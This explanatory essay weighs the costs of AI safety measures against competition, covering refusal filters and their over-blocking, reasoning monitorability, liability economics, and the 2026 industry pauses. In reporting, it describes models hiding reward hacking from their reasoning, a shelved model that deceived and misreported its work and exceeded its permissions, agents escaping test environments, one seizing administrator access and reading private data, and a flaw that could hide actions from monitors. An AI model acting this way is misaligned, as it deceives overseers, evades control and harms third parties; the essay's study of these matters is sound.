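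OpenAI based access to Astra's advanced cyber functions partly on who was asking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers got these functions first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got a version with stricter limits, and accounts OpenAI considered risky were restricted further. On OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5%. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch some of the requests the model fails to refuse.

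OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported that warning. Even tasks with no obvious connection to hacking might trigger the checks, especially if an agent ran for a long time. A ChatGPT user could review a paused action and continue, but if software was using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop. OpenAI's announcement gave no estimate of how often these interruptions would happen.

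Even a good filter could stop far more legitimate requests than criminal ones, because criminals make up a small share of users. Suppose one security request in 10,000 comes from a criminal, and a filter stops 90% of criminal requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 90 criminal ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, about 111 times as many. Checking users' identities helps because a developer can then apply a looser filter to people it has reason to trust.

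That still leaves out defenders who have not been vetted, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Excluding them also reduces safety, because flaws they would have found remain for others to exploit. Restricting access is probably right while attackers could do great damage with little skill, but it also harms people who are as hard to identify as patients waiting for a delayed drug.

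### Filters on what goes in and comes out

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen its conversations with other software. Anthropic announced such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025). It wrote rules that, for example, allowed recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, and used Claude to generate thousands of examples each of permitted and forbidden content. It then trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers.

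Anthropic's first prototype of a system to stop people getting round Claude's restrictions resisted attack well, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed so much computing power that it "might not be practical to deploy". With an improved version, attempts to get round the restrictions succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without it. This version increased computing costs by 23.7% and the share of conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled, too few to rule out chance.

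Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a successor that adds only about 1% to computing costs. Over a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 per million, compared with 3,800 per million at the earlier rate. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and the 1% applies only to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

Most of the saving comes from using the expensive classifier less. While Claude writes an answer, it produces internal numbers that it would otherwise discard. A very cheap program reads those numbers in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If the cheap check adds a fraction *a* to computing costs, the strong one adds *b*, and the cheap one passes on a fraction *f* of conversations, the total added cost is

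*a* + *fb*

Suppose the first check adds 0.2% to the compute a conversation uses, the strong check adds 40%, and 2% of conversations go to the strong check. The average added compute is 0.2% + 0.02 × 40% = 1%. The first check can also flag conversations on weak evidence, because its mistakes lead to a second check and not to a refusal. The conference paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its final system uses a fortieth of the compute that running the strong check on every conversation would.

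Anthropic also improved the filters by training them to better recognize harmless topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind the system, reports that adding rules and examples for permitted content made the filters over 40% more robust. The filters could then be stricter about other content without blocking more ordinary questions.

These filters are perhaps the clearest case in AI of an invention that moved the trade-off curve, as the better train brake did. However, they worked on a fairly narrow problem, since few people need detailed help with chemical or biological weapons. Monitoring what agents do is harder. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra that involves software tools, and says in its safety overview for the model that this has a "significant compute cost". *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a more efficient AI chip, argues that nearly every way of making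 such checks less burdensome makes something else worse. For example, OpenAI sometimes runs a slow check alongside the conversation so the user doesn't have to wait, but a harmful answer may then reach the user before the check finishes.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Monitoring an agent works better if the monitor can read the agent's reasoning, which most current models write in ordinary language before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of cases of the main kinds of cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

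Training the model not to think about cheating worked at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended that developers not train the reasoning, even though some such training would improve the model's behaviour. They called this forgone improvement the "monitorability tax".

A developer may also have to forgo a more efficient design to keep a model's reasoning readable. Each time a model writes a word or part of a word, it picks one of perhaps 200,000 possibilities, which conveys at most about 17.6 bits of information (log₂ 200,000). Its internal state consists of thousands of numbers, so a model that works on this state for longer before writing anything can pass far more information from one step to the next, but nobody can read those steps.

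Astra uses a design of this kind, known as recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) reported that the design alarmed AI safety researchers, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use. If so, OpenAI kept more of the reasoning readable by giving up some efficiency, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor anyway. In the document it published with the model, OpenAI admits a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI attributes little or none of the decline to recurrent depth. If that is right, a developer could accept this tradeoff and still lose monitorability, because reasoning can become less informative without anyone intending it.

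### Time for testing, and a model that failed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, and that it would slow development and expand its tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI also paused some training over the summer, and wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

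Customers could keep using GPT-5.6 Sol during the delay, so they lost only a few weeks of Astra's improvements over that model. They would have lost much more if Astra could do important work that no earlier model could do.

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

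The failure supports the view that alignment is part of a product's quality. OpenAI had designed the model to do complicated jobs with little supervision. An agent that misreports its work is badly suited to that, because the user has to check everything it claims to have done. Better alignment would have made the model both safer and more useful. The failure only indirectly supports Mark Zuckerberg's claim that people won't use misaligned agents, because OpenAI's staff stopped the model before customers could reject it.

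In the same tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks and had less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles. Jain also said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

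Suppose a job takes an agent 200 steps, and two of them need the user's permission. An agent that asks before every step is almost useless, and one that never asks will exceed its authority twice. Training the agent to ask more or less often only trades convenience against safety. An agent that could recognise the two steps that need permission would be safer than one that never asks, and nearly as convenient. OpenAI evidently had not found a way to train such an agent by September, and chose to release nothing.

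### When a safety score measures something else

Companies often publish safety scores that improve from one model to the next, which seems to show that more capable models are also safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how well these scores measure safety. It defines "safetywashing" as presenting a general improvement in a model's capabilities as progress on safety.

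The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, and the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed.

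| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Avoiding unethical acts in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −53% |
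| Disagreeing with the user when the user is wrong | Sycophancy | −67% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench behave like capability tests. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on two tests of how it behaves fell. Ren and colleagues warn against generalizing from this, because they found it hard to predict which tests would be independent of capability.

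One common argument that safety and usefulness go together is weaker when a safety test mostly measures accuracy, because accuracy is also part of what makes a model useful. InstructGPT's popularity is good evidence that people like a model that follows instructions, but weaker evidence that the model is safe for everyone else. People can also like a model for bad reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, although early trials with users had gone well.

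The negative correlations don't prove that the two are opposed, either. They come from comparing different models, and a more capable model may be more sycophantic only because its developer trained it harder to please users. To find out whether reducing sycophancy also reduces capability, a researcher would have to compare one model before and after the change, as Huang and colleagues did with refusals. The models are also old, and a developer that has worked on sycophancy since 2024 may have reversed the trend.

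Even a test of behaviour can accidentally reward capability. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, partly because of a test in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may have been better behaved, but a more capable model may also be better at recognising such a test. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The two tests differed in design, so both results could be right. The natural way to find out would be to read the model's reasoning in each test, but this is harder with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

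## Whether competition pays for safety

Anthropic's newer filters add about 1% to the cost of running Claude, and most companies would pay that much for safety. Pausing training or shelving a finished model costs far more. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang expect companies to accept even those costs, because customers leave a company that sells unsafe products. Critics reply that people outside the company bear most of the harm from a serious accident, and that a company that slows down may lose customers to rivals.

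### What the company saves and what everyone saves

Suppose an AI company can spend an extra $100 million on safety work that cuts the chance of a major accident from 2% to 0.5%. An accident would cost the company $2 billion in repairs, damages and lost business. On average, the work saves the company

0.015 × $2 billion = $30 million

A company that thinks only of profit will decline, because the work costs more than three times as much as it saves. But if the same accident would cost society as a whole $50 billion, the average saving is

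0.015 × $50 billion = $750 million

The company's refusal therefore leaves society $650 million worse off on average, even if its managers are careful and know all the figures. They would pay for the work only if they expected the company to bear at least $6.7 billion, or about 13%, of the loss.

Courts could in principle make the company pay for all the harm, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns, as Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the company has $5 billion in assets, a $50 billion judgment costs it only $5 billion, and the victims bear the rest. The safety work would then save it $75 million, so it would still decline to do the work. Shavell added that such a firm has little reason to buy full insurance, since it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on others.

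The largest AI companies are much richer than this. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could pay a $50 billion judgment, but perhaps not for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Dario Amodei fears a botnet could cause. It has also promised at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so after a disaster its suppliers would compete with the victims for its money. Mowshowitz also observes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds "perform identically", so investors have no financial reason to prefer a company that reduces this risk.

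Some companies aim at more than profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors could therefore approve the $100 million of safety work even though it would lower profits. But the duty is hard to enforce, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it, and the people an accident harms may own no shares.

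### How organisations drift towards an accident

The calculation above assumes that managers know how likely an accident is. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied what happens when they don't. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can do, or it has accidents. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary.

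Managers can see bankruptcy coming in the accounts, and tired workers know they are tired. It is much harder to see how close an operation is to becoming unsafe, and backup systems can hide the danger. Suppose a chemical plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. All three will fail together once in a million times. If two stop working for lack of maintenance, the risk rises to one in 100. But if a dangerous situation arises once a month, the plant will still run for about eight years, on average, before an accident, and during that time everyone has reason to think the maintenance was a waste of money.

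Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem, because the pressure to save money and effort continues after a campaign ends. He thought it better to show people where the boundary was and let them practise working near it.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then discussed the matter privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

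The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she rejected the common view that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The original design did not allow for any hot-gas damage to the rings. When engineers found such damage after an early flight, they analysed it, decided that enough margin remained, and accepted it. They later accepted worse damage for similar reasons. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". By 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and the managers could approve another launch without breaking any of NASA's rules.

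The rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F and on only three of about twenty warmer ones, but nobody at the meeting compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. If Vaughan is right, a larger fine would have done little to prevent the launch, because managers who believe a launch is safe do not expect to pay. Thiokol also had only a weak financial incentive to avoid an accident. It gave up $10 million in fees afterward, while a replacement shuttle cost the government about $1.7 billion.

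Boeing had much more at stake with the 737 MAX. In 2010 its rival Airbus began offering more fuel-efficient engines on its A320, and the next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it would have taken years longer to develop, so Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead. They were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with the new flight-control software, which it justified by citing its tanker's record. The software could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor.

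Boeing also wanted to save airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training, so its staff had a reason to present the software as a minor change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused the software to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

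American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's direct costs from the crisis exceeded $20 billion, and customers cancelled hundreds of orders. Southwest had ordered more than 200 of the aircraft, so avoiding the discount was worth at least $200 million to Boeing, about a hundredth of what the crashes cost it. Zuckerberg could fairly cite this as proof that markets punish unsafe products, though the punishment came after 346 people had died. If Boeing had faced the choice in the worked example with $20 billion to lose, spending $100 million on the safety work would have saved it $300 million. A company whose staff underestimate the danger can therefore spend too little on safety even when it bears a large part of the loss.

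The punishment also did not end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back four bolts that held it in place.

### Liability and the insurers' laboratory

In other industries, laws and court rulings have made companies pay for more of the harm they cause. From 1911, American states passed laws that made employers compensate workers for injuries at work, whoever was at fault. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that workplace deaths would be more than 20% higher without these payments. In 1916 a New York court allowed a driver to sue Buick when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The ruling made it harder for manufacturers to escape responsibility by selling through somebody else.

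Fire insurers went further and tested products themselves. Electric wiring caused many fires in the late nineteenth century, and a fire that started in a badly made lamp cost the building's insurer far more than it cost the lamp's maker. In 1893 insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year, with their support, he opened a small testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It wrote safety standards, tested samples, and let manufacturers put its label on products that passed. Its inspectors also visited factories to check that later products matched the samples.

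Insurers and city inspectors came to expect the label, so a manufacturer could gain sales by making a safer lamp. The laboratory also helped with the problem Rasmussen described. A shopkeeper might see one fire in a lifetime, but an insurer pays for thousands and can learn which devices start them.

Insurers find this harder to do for AI because they have little experience of serious AI accidents and because identical models can fail everywhere at once, whereas a fire in Boston does not make a fire in Denver more likely. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. One broker told the newspaper that the industry could cope with a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not with thousands of claims from a single faulty model.

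Nuclear power raised a similar problem, and Congress dealt with it by pooling the risk. Each American reactor site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, the owners of all the reactors must contribute to a fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This partly answers Shavell's objection, because victims can claim more than the careless company might own. It also gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. But the law caps the owners' liability at that total, and the Fukushima accident cost many times more.

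Asianet Newsable reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said labs "face significant liability if their models cause harm". Anthropic likewise warned investors that people could sue it over such harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he wants to keep this liability in full but thinks it can't ensure safety by itself. Mowshowitz agrees that "the incentives do not line up". Shavell's argument supports Amodei and Mowshowitz on the largest disasters. For smaller accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, liability and lost business may well be enough.

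### The pauses and delays of 2026

Several AI companies slowed down in 2026 although no law required it. The table lists the main cases and what had happened in each by early December.

| Measure | Reason the company gave | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta delays its Muse agent | Safety and security | Several months | Release in September |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | A model's escape from its test environment | Two weeks for part of the training | Release of GPT-6 Astra in September |
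| Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks | New Fable and Mythos models on 9 November |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in September | A research model's access to the internet | Less than two weeks | Training resumes on 1 October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks | Still in force, with a start planned for January |

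Zuckerberg offered Muse as proof that companies don't need outside pressure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He expects trust and alignment to become what most distinguishes one agent from another. Muse is a favourable case for him because it shops for its users, and they are the ones harmed if it buys the wrong thing or leaks a card number.

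OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses also protected outsiders, which makes them better evidence for his view. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic's pause became public two weeks later. Until then, the company had said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Nolan (2026) compared the two companies' decisions in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In both cases, agents had already taken unauthorised actions on the internet, so the companies learned the limits of safe operation by exceeding them.

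Anthropic later gave more details of its own failures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that an outside testing partner mistakenly left the internet connected, removing a barrier the test depended on, and four Anthropic models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model, trying to complete an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of somebody else's system, changed settings and read a person's private data.

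During its September pause, OpenAI cut off its models' internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI then fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so even a short pause can evidently help. But METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses during a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had corrected all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. On 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of the version it had shelved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that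 Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the only one in the table that, by the company's account, held back a frontier model when no incident had occurred. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that cared only about profit might have done some of this work anyway, since a thief who copied a model would take the company's most valuable property.

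Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It still concludes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. How much progress Anthropic gave up is also uncertain. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company could lose six weeks out of twelve and still advance as far as it had in twelve weeks the year before.

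Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Nobody can tell from one day's price how much of the rise came from the announcement.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise to pause training from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The new version replaced the automatic pause with more flexible responses.

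Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewriting of the policy defended it as the right decision and welcomed its regular risk reports and its move towards outside review. This person thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it would pause whatever its rivals did.

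This is strong evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic had a reputation for caution and a legal duty to consider the public, and it still gave up a demanding promise because its rivals had made no similar one. But nine months later it delayed a model on its own. The two decisions are compatible because a company that delays voluntarily can choose a time when waiting would do it little harm. The old pledge might have forced Anthropic to stop when it was already behind, when competition makes stopping most damaging and customers and investors are least likely to forgive it.

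Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it can counter the race to the bottom, which he also considers "very real". It probably works best for practices that employees can see and rivals can copy cheaply, and less well for a months-long pause, which is easy to see but expensive to copy.

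### The employees' letter and Huang's answer

In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Ezra Klein put this to Jensen Huang in September, and Dina reports that Huang rejected the premise. Huang said that nobody was forcing the companies to sell untested products, and that a company should not ship a product that is not ready. He also said that if they had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and that a company selling unsafe products could face civil and perhaps criminal liability. But he supported the letter's call for outside safety auditors.

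Huang is right that nobody orders a company to release a model, but the employees were describing what happens to a company that waits. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so those newer models were bringing in roughly $1 billion a week. If a six-week delay sent a tenth of that business to rivals, Anthropic would lose about $600 million, far more than the $30 million the company in the worked example saves by preventing accidents. Many customers would keep using the older model, though, so the true loss might be much smaller.

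If every company waited six weeks, each would keep most of its customers. A delay that is too expensive for one company alone may therefore be affordable if they all delay. The employees can be right about the pressure even if every executive sincerely wants to be careful. The prospect of keeping its customers also gives a company a selfish reason to call for a general slowdown. The investor Michael Burry has asked whether such calls are partly meant to protect established companies from competition, according to Asianet Newsable.

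Huang also told Klein that it was new to him for chief executives to seek exemptions from antitrust or product liability rules in order to slow down. He has a point about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. But Amodei has not asked for any relief from liability.

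In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until researchers could better understand and monitor their models. One measure might be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki had not said where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. By early December the companies had no binding agreement, and Congress had not imposed such limits. When American railways faced a similar problem with brakes and couplers, Congress gave them all the same deadline, so no railway had to rely on its rivals' promises.
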